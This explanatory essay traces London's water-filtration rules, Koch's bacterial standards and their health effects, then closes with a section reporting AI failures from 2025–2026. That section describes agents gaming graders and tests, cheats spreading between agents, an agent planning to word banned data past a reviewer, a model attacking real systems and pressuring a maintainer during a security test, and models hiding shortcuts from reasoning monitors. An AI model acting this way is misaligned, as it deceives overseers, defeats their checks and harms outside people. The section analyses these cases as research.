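The gaps between grains of sand are many times wider than a bacterium, so new sand lets most bacteria through. A bed starts to work properly only after river water has stood on it, usually for at least a day. Clay, algae and scraps of dead plants settle on the surface, and microbes grow among them and bind them into a slimy film. Koch called this layer the real filter and described it as mud that strained the water. The layer catches bacteria as the water seeps through, and more bacteria stick to the slime on the grains just below. Protozoa, which are larger single-celled organisms, eat many of the trapped bacteria. Biologists later worked out how the slime and protozoa help remove bacteria.

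The same layer slowly clogs the bed. When too little water gets through, workers drain the bed and scrape off the top of the sand, which removes the part that did most of the cleaning. At Altona, a city next to Hamburg, one filter's water had 20 to 30 colonies per cubic centimetre before workers renewed the sand. The count then jumped to 1,364 and was still 468 and 244 on the next two days.

Frost or a rush of incoming water can break the layer and let water pass quickly through the sand. Filtering too fast also carries bacteria past the layer. Customers may not see any of these faults, because even a poor bed catches much of the coarser dirt, and a few thousand bacteria per cubic centimetre are far too few to cloud the water. Koch noted that engineers could often see a fault by looking through a long cylinder of the water, but that the same water might look clear in a tumbler.

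The filters at an asylum in Nietleben, near the German city of Halle, failed almost completely. They were too small from the start, designed for the water standing on the sand to sink 170 mm an hour, and the number of residents then grew from 700 to about 1,000. To get enough water through, the attendant scraped two of the three filters every week in summer and all three in winter. He put each back into use about 45 minutes after letting the water in, so the cleaning layer hardly had time to form.

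When cholera broke out early in 1893, the asylum had been filtering its water every day for ten years. Its managers had relied on occasional chemical tests, which showed no ammonia or nitrous acid, although staff often found the water too dirty to drink. After the outbreak, one of Koch's colleagues counted 302,400 bacteria per cubic centimetre in the river water and 52,410 after filtering. Investigators also found the cholera bacterium in the filtered water.

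### Percy Frankland's counts in London

Percy Frankland, a chemist and the son of Edward Frankland, applied Koch's method to London's water, starting with small laboratory filters. *The removal of micro-organisms from water* (1885) describes his tests of how well sand, coke, charcoal and other materials held back microbes. Coke proved to be a very good barrier, although chemists had thought it of little use because it did not react with anything in the water. Animal charcoal worked at first, but after a month the water leaving it contained many more microbes. A material's effect on the chemistry of water was therefore a poor guide to its effect on bacteria.

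From 1886 to 1888 he made monthly bacterial counts for the Local Government Board. Thames water at Hampton contained from about 1,070 bacteria per cubic centimetre in one July to 92,000 in one January. The companies using the Thames removed a yearly average of 96.7 to 98.4 per cent of the bacteria, while the East London Company, which used the Lea, removed 95.3 to 96.5 per cent.

These percentages probably understate how well the filters worked, because many of the bacteria in the filtered water had grown on the gravel under the sand and in the channels beyond it. In August 1892 the river water reaching the Lambeth Company's works had about 1,400 bacteria per cubic centimetre, and at the end of September it had about 7,000. The filtered water averaged 27 in August and 30 in September. If most of those bacteria had come through the sand from the river, the September count should have been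 about five times the August count.

Frankland also used the counts to test what made a filter effective. In 1886 he ranked the five Thames companies by their storage, depth of fine sand, speed of filtering and frequency of cleaning, and predicted that the West Middlesex would have the purest water, followed by the Chelsea, the Southwark and Vauxhall, the Grand Junction and the Lambeth. Over the three years, the West Middlesex did best and the Lambeth worst by average monthly rank, and the Grand Junction did better than he had expected. Five companies are too few to show which of the four factors mattered, but the result supports Bolton's general approach, since three of the factors were close to conditions Bolton had set without any way of measuring bacteria.

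Frankland was wrong about the fourth factor, frequent cleaning. He had assumed that beds become less effective with use, but in 1892 he sampled filters that had gone as long as 76 days without cleaning and found no decline. Inspectors who judged beds by how recently they had been cleaned would have preferred the one that produced his worst sample. That sample, the only one of his 61 samples of filtered water with more than 100 colonies, came from a New River filter that had been working for just one day since its last cleaning.

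### Hamburg and Altona, 1892

In August 1892 cholera broke out in Hamburg, which pumped unfiltered drinking water from an upstream point on the river Elbe. Altona, practically part of the same city, took its water from the Elbe about seven miles downstream of the main sewers, after the river had received the waste of nearly 800,000 people, but filtered it slowly through sand. A third town, Wandsbek, had filtered water from a fairly clean lake. *History of Sanitation* gives the following figures.

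| City | Population | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 640,000 | 8,605 | 134.4 |
| Altona | 143,000 | 328 | 23.0 |
| Wandsbek | 20,000 | 43 | 22.0 |

Hamburg's death rate was almost six times Altona's, and even this understates the effect of the water. Koch reported about 500 cases in Altona and attributed at least 400 of them to infection in Hamburg, contact with the harbour, or other people infected in those ways. Along one street on the boundary, only the Hamburg side had cholera. The Hamburger Platz, a crowded group of workers' houses, belonged to Hamburg but received Altona's water. Nobody there caught the disease, although there were many cases in the Hamburg houses all round it.

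The comparison resembles Snow's in south London, except that Altona had by far the dirtier source, unlike the Lambeth Company in 1854. Altona's advantage must have come from its filters, so the comparison provided the evidence for filtration that London's own epidemics never had.

Max von Pettenkofer, who still supported the older theories, accepted that unfiltered water had played a part, but thought it had only brought dirt into the houses and soil, where the cholera germ could then develop. Koch replied convincingly that people and animals left far more dirt in a city every day than the water could, and that Hamburg had some of the best drains in the world. He also observed that both sides would now have to recommend filtering, whatever they thought it did.

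Altona's protection failed in January and February 1893, when scattered cases of cholera appeared across the city, some in people who had never left home. The number of bacteria in the filtered water had reached 1,516 per cubic centimetre on 12 January. On 3 February workers drained the worst of the ten filters and found that the surface of the sand had frozen. They had started to clean it in late January, when the weather seemed mild enough, but the temperature had suddenly dropped to about −17°C.

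Water could then get through only where the ice had melted, so it rushed through a small part of the bed. Engineers calculated the speed from the whole area, so the filter appeared to be running at a safe 80 mm an hour or less. A rule about speed would not have caught this failure. A test of the city's mixed supply would not have been much help on 1 February either, because the main reservoir had only 154 colonies per cubic centimetre while at least two filters were working badly.

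Altona's doctors had suspected the waterworks for years, because outbreaks of typhoid, another disease that spreads through water, kept following long frosts. The works' director had disputed that ice was to blame. Testing each filter separately let investigators find the faulty bed and inspect it.

### Koch's rules

Koch concluded that filters gave good protection only with close supervision. He proposed three rules:

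1. Water should pass through a filter at no more than 100 mm an hour, and every filter should have a device to control and show its speed.
2. An analyst should test the water from each working filter once a day.
3. Filtered water with more than 100 colonies per cubic centimetre should not enter the clean-water reservoir, and every filter should have an outlet for getting rid of such water.

The first is a process rule, and similar limits already existed. Bolton's limit was 2.5 gallons per square foot an hour, equivalent to a layer of water 122 mm deep, which is 22 per cent faster than Koch's limit of 100 mm an hour. Long before engineers could count bacteria, they had arrived at a speed of about 100 mm an hour by checking how clear the filtered water was. This check led them to a reasonable speed, but they could not use it to detect when a particular bed had failed.

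The speed of filtering may also have mattered less than Koch thought. The *Report on vital statistics and sanitary work for the year 1894* describes a long series of experiments in Massachusetts in which the rate made little difference if it was steady, although the bed stopped fewer bacteria after it was scraped. Koch himself wrote that, strictly speaking, his second and third rules would be enough.

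The third rule is a numerical performance standard, a kind of rule nobody could have written in 1852. Koch set the limit at 100 colonies because water from a filter in good condition stayed below that count whether the river water contained a few hundred bacteria or several hundred thousand. A higher count was therefore a sign that something was wrong with the filter. He did not base the limit on how many bacteria it takes to make someone ill, and he did not want anyone to discard water automatically for a count of 101 or 105.

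The bacterial count was therefore still a proxy, but a much better one than clearness. Dangerous bacteria are about the same size as harmless ones, and there was no sign that sand filtered them differently, so a bed that let many harmless bacteria through would probably let cholera through too.

Koch's standard also gave engineers more freedom. If a waterworks always met the limit, he would let its manager decide how to clean the beds, how thin the sand could get and whether to roof the filters. If a waterworks refused bacterial testing, he wanted the state to inspect every possible source of failure. In quiet periods he would accept a test of the mixed water every three days, as long as the works strictly controlled the filtration speed. Colonies took time to grow, so Koch suggested warmer incubation to get results sooner, but a city with little storage might still drink the water before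 the analyst had counted them.

### Four tests of London's water in 1892

The London County Council's report for 1892 has the figures to compare the old and new meanings of "effectually filter". It gives most companies' filtration rates and summarises the colony counts that Edward Frankland reported for the last eight months of the year. Collectors took the samples at the works as the water left the filters, sealed the tubes and packed them in ice. The comparison below excludes the Kent Company because the company supplied well water, which the Act did not generally require it to filter.

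In the table, a pass for clearness means only that the water had too few bacteria to cloud it, and does not rule out cloudiness from mud. The two speed tests use each company's highest monthly average. A company fails the colony test if any sample had more than 100 colonies per cubic centimetre.

| Company | Highest monthly rate, mm an hour | Colonies, lowest to highest | Clearness | Bolton's rate (122 mm) | Koch's rate (100 mm) | Koch's count (100) |
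|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea | Within Koch's limit | 3–16 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| West Middlesex | 65 | 3–32 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| East London | 65 | 4–134 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Grand Junction | 110 | 10–236 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| New River | 113 | 3–140 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lambeth | Above Koch's limit | 4–138 | Pass | Uncertain | Fail | Fail |
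| Southwark and Vauxhall | 171 | 2–996 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All seven companies pass the test for clearness, but only Chelsea and the West Middlesex pass all four tests. Slow filtering did not guarantee a good result every day. The East London Company filtered as slowly as the West Middlesex, at about half Bolton's limit, and had the most storage of the companies using river water, yet at least one of its samples exceeded Koch's limit.

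Southwark and Vauxhall's filtration rate averaged 73 mm an hour over the year, which would have met either limit, but it averaged 171 mm an hour in the fastest month. The company could store only two and a half days' supply, less than any other company with a published figure, so it had little choice about when to take water from the river. Its third filter produced the sample with 996 colonies.

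The highest counts were exceptional and most samples were closer to the lowest, so these failures do not mean that the companies regularly supplied bad water. Koch would have expected a company to divert the water from the faulty filter that day and find out what had gone wrong. The tests of speed also make the companies look better than they should. As the London County Council's medical officer pointed out, even a monthly average hides the fastest hours, when a filter is most likely to fail.

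The rates also changed from year to year. In 1893 the Grand Junction's highest monthly average rose to 2.56 gallons, or 125 mm, an hour, according to the London County Council, so it exceeded Bolton's limit as well.

None of these companies had clearly broken the law, since the Act did not define "effectually filter". Scientists had made the phrase measurable, but Parliament had not changed what a court could enforce. The medical officer printed Koch's rules alongside his call for "some authoritative definition" of the phrase, but he did not get one. In a later report, the London County Council was still suggesting that the Local Government Board might decide the matter, and warned that without a definition the duty was "of much less effect".

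### Public ownership and chlorine

In March 1892 the government named a royal commission under Lord Balfour of Burleigh to consider whether London's water sources would be enough for its growing population. According to Hansard, its members included engineers, a geologist, a chemist and a physician. Percy Frankland gave them the results of his 61 samples that November. In September 1893 the commission reported unanimously that London could rely on the Thames, the Lea and its wells for decades. The Spectator welcomed this as an answer to alarmists. The commission also recommended large storage reservoirs at Staines, which it thought would allow London to take 300 million gallons a day from the Thames.

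This decision made London permanently dependent on good filtering. Edward Frankland had spent years urging the city to abandon its rivers, but he now accepted this dependence because he thought efficient filters removed the health objection to river water. In a report quoted by the London County Council in 1896, he blamed the deaths in London's last three cholera epidemics on a lack of attention to filtration. That overstates the role of filtration in 1854, when the two southern companies differed mainly in where they took their water.

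The council's medical officer was less confident, replying that analysts tested only tiny samples, so finding no dangerous organisms in the rivers did not prove that there were none. He added that filters greatly reduced the number of bacteria but did not stop them all, and that everything depended on what Frankland meant by "efficient". The argument supports Hamlin's view that bacteriology did not end disputes over safe water, because people still had to decide how far to trust the tests. But the two men were now disagreeing about a small remaining risk, and both knew how a filter could fail.

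A second royal commission, set up in 1897, favoured buying out the companies, partly because it thought a public authority should be responsible for making river water safe "by scientific treatment". Parliament created the Metropolitan Water Board in 1902. The Board took over from the eight companies in 1904 and compensated their shareholders with about £47 million of stock. It could then apply one set of tests to nearly all of London's water and act on the results without first proving a breach of the 1852 Act.

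The Board's director of water examination, Alexander Houston, studied how long typhoid bacteria survived in river water and found that most of them died in storage. This gave the Board a new reason to keep large reservoirs. Houston had also helped treat Lincoln's water with a chlorine compound during a typhoid epidemic in 1905.

In 1916, during the First World War, the Board needed to save the coal it burned to pump Thames water into the Staines reservoirs. Houston had the river water treated with chlorine and sent to the filters without the long storage. The Board could replace storage with chlorine because it knew how storage affected the bacteria and could check whether chlorine had the same effect. Under the old rule, an official could tell that a company had skipped a required step, but not whether a different step would protect people equally well.

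Victorian officials had already spread chlorine compounds in drains and streets to remove smells. Treating drinking water required a dose strong enough to kill bacteria but weak enough to leave the water drinkable. Houston's staff could check whether they had used enough by counting the surviving bacteria.

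## How much of London's better health the water rules explain

London had no cholera epidemic after 1866, and its death rate from waterborne disease halved between 1871 and 1894. The 1852 Act explains only part of this improvement, because in the same decades London built its main sewers, closed most of its shallow wells and moved to a constant water supply, and many people probably ate better. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2018), in *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866*, think it very likely that the rules on sources and filtering helped prevent major outbreaks, except when a company broke them in 1866. The number of lives the rules saved is much harder to estimate.

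### Cholera in London and elsewhere

Davenport and colleagues list the deaths in each epidemic. A Southwark medical officer printed the rates below. The last column is the total deaths for England and Wales minus London's.

| Epidemic | London deaths | London deaths per 10,000 people | Deaths in the rest of England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–32 | 5,275 | No comparable rate | 16,607 |
| 1848–49 | 14,137 | 62 | 39,156 |
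| 1853–54 | 10,738 | 43 | 9,359 |
| 1866 | 5,596 | 18 | 8,782 |

The 1832 count of cholera deaths is probably too low, because civil registration of deaths began only in 1837 and the authorities relied on voluntary reports, which missed many small outbreaks. The later totals are more reliable, although deaths within London are not always easy to assign to a district. Stieva (2023), in *Public Health Interventions in Historical Perspective*, found that more people died of cholera in institutions in 1866 than in the earlier epidemics, which changes the pattern across districts.

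Comparing London with the rest of the country is a rough way to allow for national influences, such as better quarantine. From 1848–49 to 1866, cholera deaths fell by 60 per cent in London but by 78 per cent elsewhere, so this comparison shows no benefit from the Act. From 1853–54 to 1866, they fell by 48 per cent in London and by only 6 per cent elsewhere. The second comparison is more relevant, because 1853–54 was the last epidemic before the Act's duties took effect. But it rests on only two epidemics, and the figures depended heavily on which towns cholera happened to reach. Other towns had also improved their water by 1866, which makes the Act's effect look smaller, while London's new sewers make it look larger.

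Quarantine cannot explain much of the low death toll in 1866. Britain enforced it more strictly that year, but cholera still reached districts all over the country and killed few people in most of them. Local officials were also isolating patients and destroying or disinfecting their bedding more consistently, which probably helped. Quarantine may explain more of London's better health after 1866, since cholera seldom reached the river and the city's filters were therefore seldom tested against it.

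### Typhoid and diarrhoea

Typhoid would be a better test of ordinary years, but officials did not record it separately from typhus, a disease spread by lice, until 1869, when the companies had already been required to filter for thirteen years. Across England and Wales, typhoid deaths fell steeply in the 1870s and early 1880s, changed little until about 1900 and then fell again. Diarrhoea deaths fell somewhat in the 1870s and 1880s, rose in the hot summers of the 1890s and fell decisively only after 1900. Dysentery, which officials recorded separately from 1848, had almost gone by 1880.

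Troesken, Tynan and Yang (2021), in *What are the Health Benefits of a Constant Water Supply?*, combined London's deaths from cholera, typhoid, dysentery and diarrhoea into a single rate. This rate was rising in the years before 1871, although the companies were supposedly filtering their water. It then halved by 1894, rose in the late 1890s and dropped sharply after 1905, partly because of new controls on shellfish contaminated by sewage.

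The combined rate is a poor measure of water quality, so its rise before 1871 is weak evidence against the Act. By 1875, diarrhoea accounted for about four-fifths of such deaths in England and Wales, according to *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2022), and most of the dead were small children. The germs that cause ordinary diarrhoea spread mainly through food, hands and perhaps flies. In one survey, contaminated water caused 83 per cent of past outbreaks of classical cholera and 74 per cent of typhoid outbreaks, but at most 20 per cent of outbreaks of several milder infections.

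Babies seem to have drunk little untreated water. In 1849 cholera killed 20.5 people per thousand in Rotherhithe and 0.8 in St George, Hanover Square. Yet Davenport and colleagues found that babies aged six to eleven months died at almost the same rate in the two districts, 45.3 and 45.1. Cleaner water could therefore save many adults and older children without lowering infant mortality much.

### Wells, sewers and food

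The source and filtration rules took effect within a few months of each other in 1855. The other main changes came later.

| Change | When it mostly happened |
|---|---|
| Main sewers | 1860–74, with the principal lines finished by 1865 |
| Closure of shallow wells | 1860s and 1870s |
| Constant supply | 1875–1900 |

Closing the wells removed a danger that the Act had not addressed. Hardy cites an 1872 survey that listed 161 public wells as closed and 36 as still open. Closing them also made Londoners more dependent on the water companies, so the quality of piped water mattered more. At the Aldgate Pump, a medical officer arranged for the New River Company to supply the water secretly, and people complained about the taste only when a tap replaced the pump.

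Nobody has measured the effect of London's sewers district by district. Aidt and colleagues compared the money that councils in other large English cities had invested in sewers and waterworks with later death rates. They followed each city over time and adjusted for changes such as its age structure and birth rate. In eleven cities with public waterworks, sewers explained about 13 per cent of the fall in deaths from all causes between 1880 and 1909, and sewers and waterworks together about 17 per cent. Sewers appeared to reduce deaths more where a city had also invested in water, but this result was not significant under their strictest test.

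Earlier spending on water may have achieved more. In Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and Salford, investment in water was associated with lower infant mortality between 1845 and 1884, but the link weakened afterwards. This suggests that a city gains most from its first fairly clean supply, though the evidence covers only four towns and fits poorly with the view that infants avoided untreated water.

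Historians using similar English records have reached very different conclusions. Aidt and colleagues report that Chapman attributed up to 60 per cent of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900 to public investment, which he measured by towns' total debts, including money borrowed for things like trams and gasworks. Harris and Hinde found no clear link between sanitary loans and mortality, and pointed out that death rates fell in the countryside too.

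That last point supports Thomas McKeown's argument that better living standards, especially better food, reduced mortality before the twentieth century more than public health measures did. Better food may well explain much of the general decline, but it does not explain the fall in cholera well, because cholera killed well-fed people and healthy young adults as well as the poor. Diet also cannot explain why neighbours with different water companies died at such different rates in 1854.

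### What constant supply added

Filtering could protect customers only if the water stayed clean on its way to them. When an intermittent supply was off, the pressure in the pipes dropped and foul water could leak in. The cisterns where customers stored the water were also dirty. In a modern study of paired neighbourhoods in India, 99.3 per cent of samples from constant supplies were free of *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, compared with 68.3 per cent from intermittent ones.

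Troesken and colleagues estimated how much London gained from the change. They divided the city into 20 districts with fixed boundaries and followed them from 1860 to 1910. No one had recorded how many homes in each district had constant supply, so they worked it out from the companies' figures. They multiplied the share of each company's customers with constant supply by the share of the district's people that the company served in 1904, and added the results. Their model was, in simplified form:

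log(waterborne deaths per 10,000) = β × share of homes with constant supply + district effect + year effect + controls

This again applies the difference-in-differences method, now to many districts and years. The estimate depends mainly on differences in timing between districts, and slow negotiations with landlords over plumbing caused much of that variation. In 1883 a magistrate fined a Newington landlord £10 for failing to install proper fittings, after one of his houses had wasted more than 5,000 gallons a day.

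For 1871 to 1900, when most of the change happened, the estimate of β was −0.24 with controls for population density and other causes of death. At that value, raising constant-supply coverage from 20 to 80 per cent would reduce waterborne deaths by about 13 per cent. The actual rate halved between 1871 and 1894, so constant supply explains about a fifth of the decline on the model's logarithmic scale. The estimates are larger when earlier and later years are included, and by those estimates constant supply explains 27 to 40 per cent of the decline between 1860 and 1910.

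The researchers also looked at deaths that constant supply should not have affected. They found no significant effect on deaths from violence, or on deaths from all non-waterborne causes combined. Wealth is also an unlikely explanation, because the poor East End got constant supply first.

Better filtering may account for some of the benefit that the study attributes to constant supply. The study's measure changes over time only through company-wide figures, so if a company improved its filters while extending constant supply, the estimated effect of constant supply would include the benefit of both. The Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall companies were adding reservoirs and filters in the 1870s. The study also cannot measure what the 1852 duties achieved, because they applied to all the companies using river water at almost the same time. The gain from constant supply is due mostly to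 the 1871 Act, because the 1852 Act's provision for it had failed.

Public ownership probably does not explain London's improvement before 1904, because the water companies were still private. It may have helped elsewhere. Beach, Troesken and Tynan (2016), in *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems?*, studied more than 600 districts of England and Wales and found that typhoid deaths fell by nearly 20 per cent when a council took over the waterworks.

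### The dispute over American filters

The best-known estimate of filtration's effect on mortality comes from David Cutler and Grant Miller, who originally calculated that filtration explained 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality in American cities between 1900 and 1936. When Anderson, Charles and Rees checked the data, they found that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths had been copied wrongly. Correcting the counts reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality from about 35 per cent to about 12 per cent.

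In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, their own study of 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) again linked filtration to an 11 to 12 per cent reduction in infant mortality. They found no sign that chlorination, sewage treatment or bacterial standards for milk had contributed to the decline. They suggested better nutrition and living conditions instead, as an "educated guess".

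In a reply, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected the errors and accepted a smaller effect on infants, but still attributed 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality to filtration. The dispute is therefore mainly about deaths at other ages and from other causes. Neither estimate applies directly to London in 1856, because American engineers already knew about bacteria when they built their filters.

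### Separating the source rule from filtration

The source rule has the stronger evidence from London itself. Lambeth's customers died of cholera at a far lower rate in 1854, after the company moved upriver, although better treatment at its new works may have contributed. Hull, by contrast, began taking water in about 1844 from a tidal river that also received its sewage, and it suffered a severe epidemic in 1849 even though its drains were much better than in 1832.

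Davenport and colleagues also compared 307 English and Welsh towns in the 1848–49 epidemic. Among towns that were not seaports, those on tidal water had 3.6 times the odds of high cholera mortality. When the researchers also adjusted for which towns made textiles, the estimate fell to 3.2 and was no longer statistically significant, so the comparison only modestly supports a ban on tidal water.

The best evidence on filtration comes from outside London. Altona's filters protected it from cholera in 1892 although its river water was dirtier than Hamburg's, and in Philadelphia typhoid deaths fell quickly after the city began filtering, while diarrhoea deaths hardly changed. In London, Troesken and colleagues date the first filter beds of the Grand Junction, the West Middlesex and the Southwark and Vauxhall companies to 1855, the year all three moved their intakes. By Snow's account, Southwark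 and Vauxhall already filtered its water coarsely before 1855, but its new works still changed the source and the treatment together. For these three companies' customers, the benefit of the intake rule therefore can't be separated from that of the filtration rule.

### How much the Act mattered

There is a good case that the 1852 Act did little to improve London's health. *Benefits of Sanitation*, a note of October 1881, described the city's health as "practically stationary" in the thirty years to 1870, which include the Act's first fourteen years in force. It estimated that improvements in the following decade had saved at least 70,000 lives. Those improvements coincided with the 1871 Act, the completion of the sewers and the closure of the wells. Edward Frankland found that most of the river companies were still filtering inefficiently in 1871. Lambeth's move was not a result of the 1852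 Act either, because the company had decided on it five years before Parliament acted.

Even a rule that ended cholera altogether would hardly have changed London's average death rate. The three epidemics from 1848 to 1866 killed about 123 people per 10,000 in total, or roughly 7 a year on average. London's death rate from all causes was 215 per 10,000 in 1880, and had been lower in only three of the previous forty years. Cholera therefore caused only about 3 per cent of London's deaths between 1848 and 1866.

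The case that the Act mattered a great deal therefore depends on epidemics. Davenport and colleagues argue that even crude measures, such as roughly filtering water taken from above the tide, could prevent many deaths because the deadliest intestinal diseases depended most on water. In 1866 about 7 in every 10,000 Londoners outside the East End, where four-fifths of the population lived, died of cholera. If they had died at London's 1853–54 rate of 43, the epidemic would have killed about 9,000 more people. The new sewers, isolation of the sick or luck saved some of those lives, so the Act probably saved fewer than 9,000. It still probably saved thousands, because the company that had broken the filtration rule supplied the one large area where cholera got out of control.

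## AI failures that are observed but not yet explained, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers recorded AI systems cheating on tests, misleading the people who check them and, in a few cases, attacking real organisations during security exercises. Researchers can often reproduce this behaviour, but they disagree about its cause, as doctors did about the cause of cholera in 1852.

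### How developers train a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. In the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous collection of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and programming this way, and also how people behave in novels, news reports and online arguments.

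Next, developers train the model to act as a helpful assistant, using examples of good answers and people's judgements of which answers are better. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automated tests that the code must pass.

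Developers choose the text, tasks and scores used to train a model, but they do not write the rules the finished model follows. They can print out every number in it without learning why it gave a particular answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the search for such reasons to turning a compiled program back into code a person can read. The researchers started with models of one or two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96.

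Many recent models write out their working, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. It can leave out what actually influenced the answer, even though it looks like a statement of reasons and safety researchers read it for signs of trouble. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this problem. The paper is from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

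### Reward hacking and deception

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure by a shortcut that the system's makers did not intend. Developers would like to train a model directly on what they want it to achieve, but for most tasks that is impractical or impossible to compute, so they train it to raise a grader's score instead. The score can then rise without any improvement in what the developers want. *Countdown-Code*, a small test environment, lets researchers measure both the score and true performance. The model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks the solution, and the researchers compare how often it passes the check with how often its answer is correct.

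At Google DeepMind, 100 AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps without supervision) were trying to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that the grader blocked only four Lean commands and did not stop it from redefining symbols. It could therefore make a conjecture trivially true by changing what its symbols meant, without altering the text. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

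*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. The study also produced an example of a related kind of deception. An AI agent that needed a reviewer's approval for its training data was considering a type of data that the rules banned. It reasoned that if it varied the wording enough, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern."

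### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran the largest recent experiments on reward hacking, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, with each working session of a model counted as one agent. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions banned tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

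Some agents could also read a record of what their teammates had submitted. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used for about four-fifths of the sessions. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
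| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |
| Work by six neighbours in a network of 256, none of whom cheated | 2% |
| Work by six neighbours in a network of 256, at least one of whom cheated | 44% |

Vaid suggests two reasons for the spread, both of which probably contribute. Agents may take the label "accepted" as permission, since changing only the label made a large difference. The record also gives them a working method, which would explain why so many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected.

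Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one ranking of models should not carry much weight. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with the same kind of fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

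Agents that copy a cheat in ordinary use may already have been looking for one. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about an incident in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, because the agents probably found the board only while exploring ways to cheat. An earlier search for cheats cannot explain the gap between 4 and 94 per cent if the agents differed only in what the record contained. But some of the second group's record did not come from the experimenter, and nobody has measured how often agents copy cheats in normal work.

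### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It asked one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did then, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

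In the worst run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Flaws in the test partly caused the behaviour. Cyber Daily, a trade publication, quotes AISI as saying that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. AISI also said it had not been clear beforehand that models with safety training needed to be told explicitly not to manipulate people.

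Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations to look for causes in the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. A simple misunderstanding therefore does not explain every case. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent example.

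Incidents this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal activity. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and the search found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. All four happened in exercises where the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation. The count is a minimum, because the search did not cover the AISI test and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

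### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training a model against bad conduct may remove only the signs of it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

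Anyone who tracked only how openly the model discussed the shortcut would have thought the penalty was working, much as clear water reassured Londoners. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Google uses this result to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The finding was only partly a surprise. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Vaid also cites a 2026 study that found concealment even when the penalty applied only to the model's final actions. Not penalizing the reasoning is therefore sensible, but may not prevent concealment.

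### Four explanations

One explanation for the cheating is flawed rewards. If a grader rewards shortcuts, training will produce models that take them, and no further motive is needed. If so, cheating should increase with more reinforcement learning and decrease when developers repair their graders. Consistent with this, researchers found substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, than in the related model DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. But flawed rewards cannot explain everything in Vaid's results, since the same model with the same weights cheated rarely or nearly always depending on what it had just read.

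A second possibility is that training gives a model goals of its own, such as completing the task or passing the check, which it then pursues in situations its developers never intended. Such a model would be expected to behave consistently across settings and to hide its conduct when honesty would interfere with its goals. The AISI incident is consistent with a strong drive to finish the task, because the model attacked even where it could state the harm.

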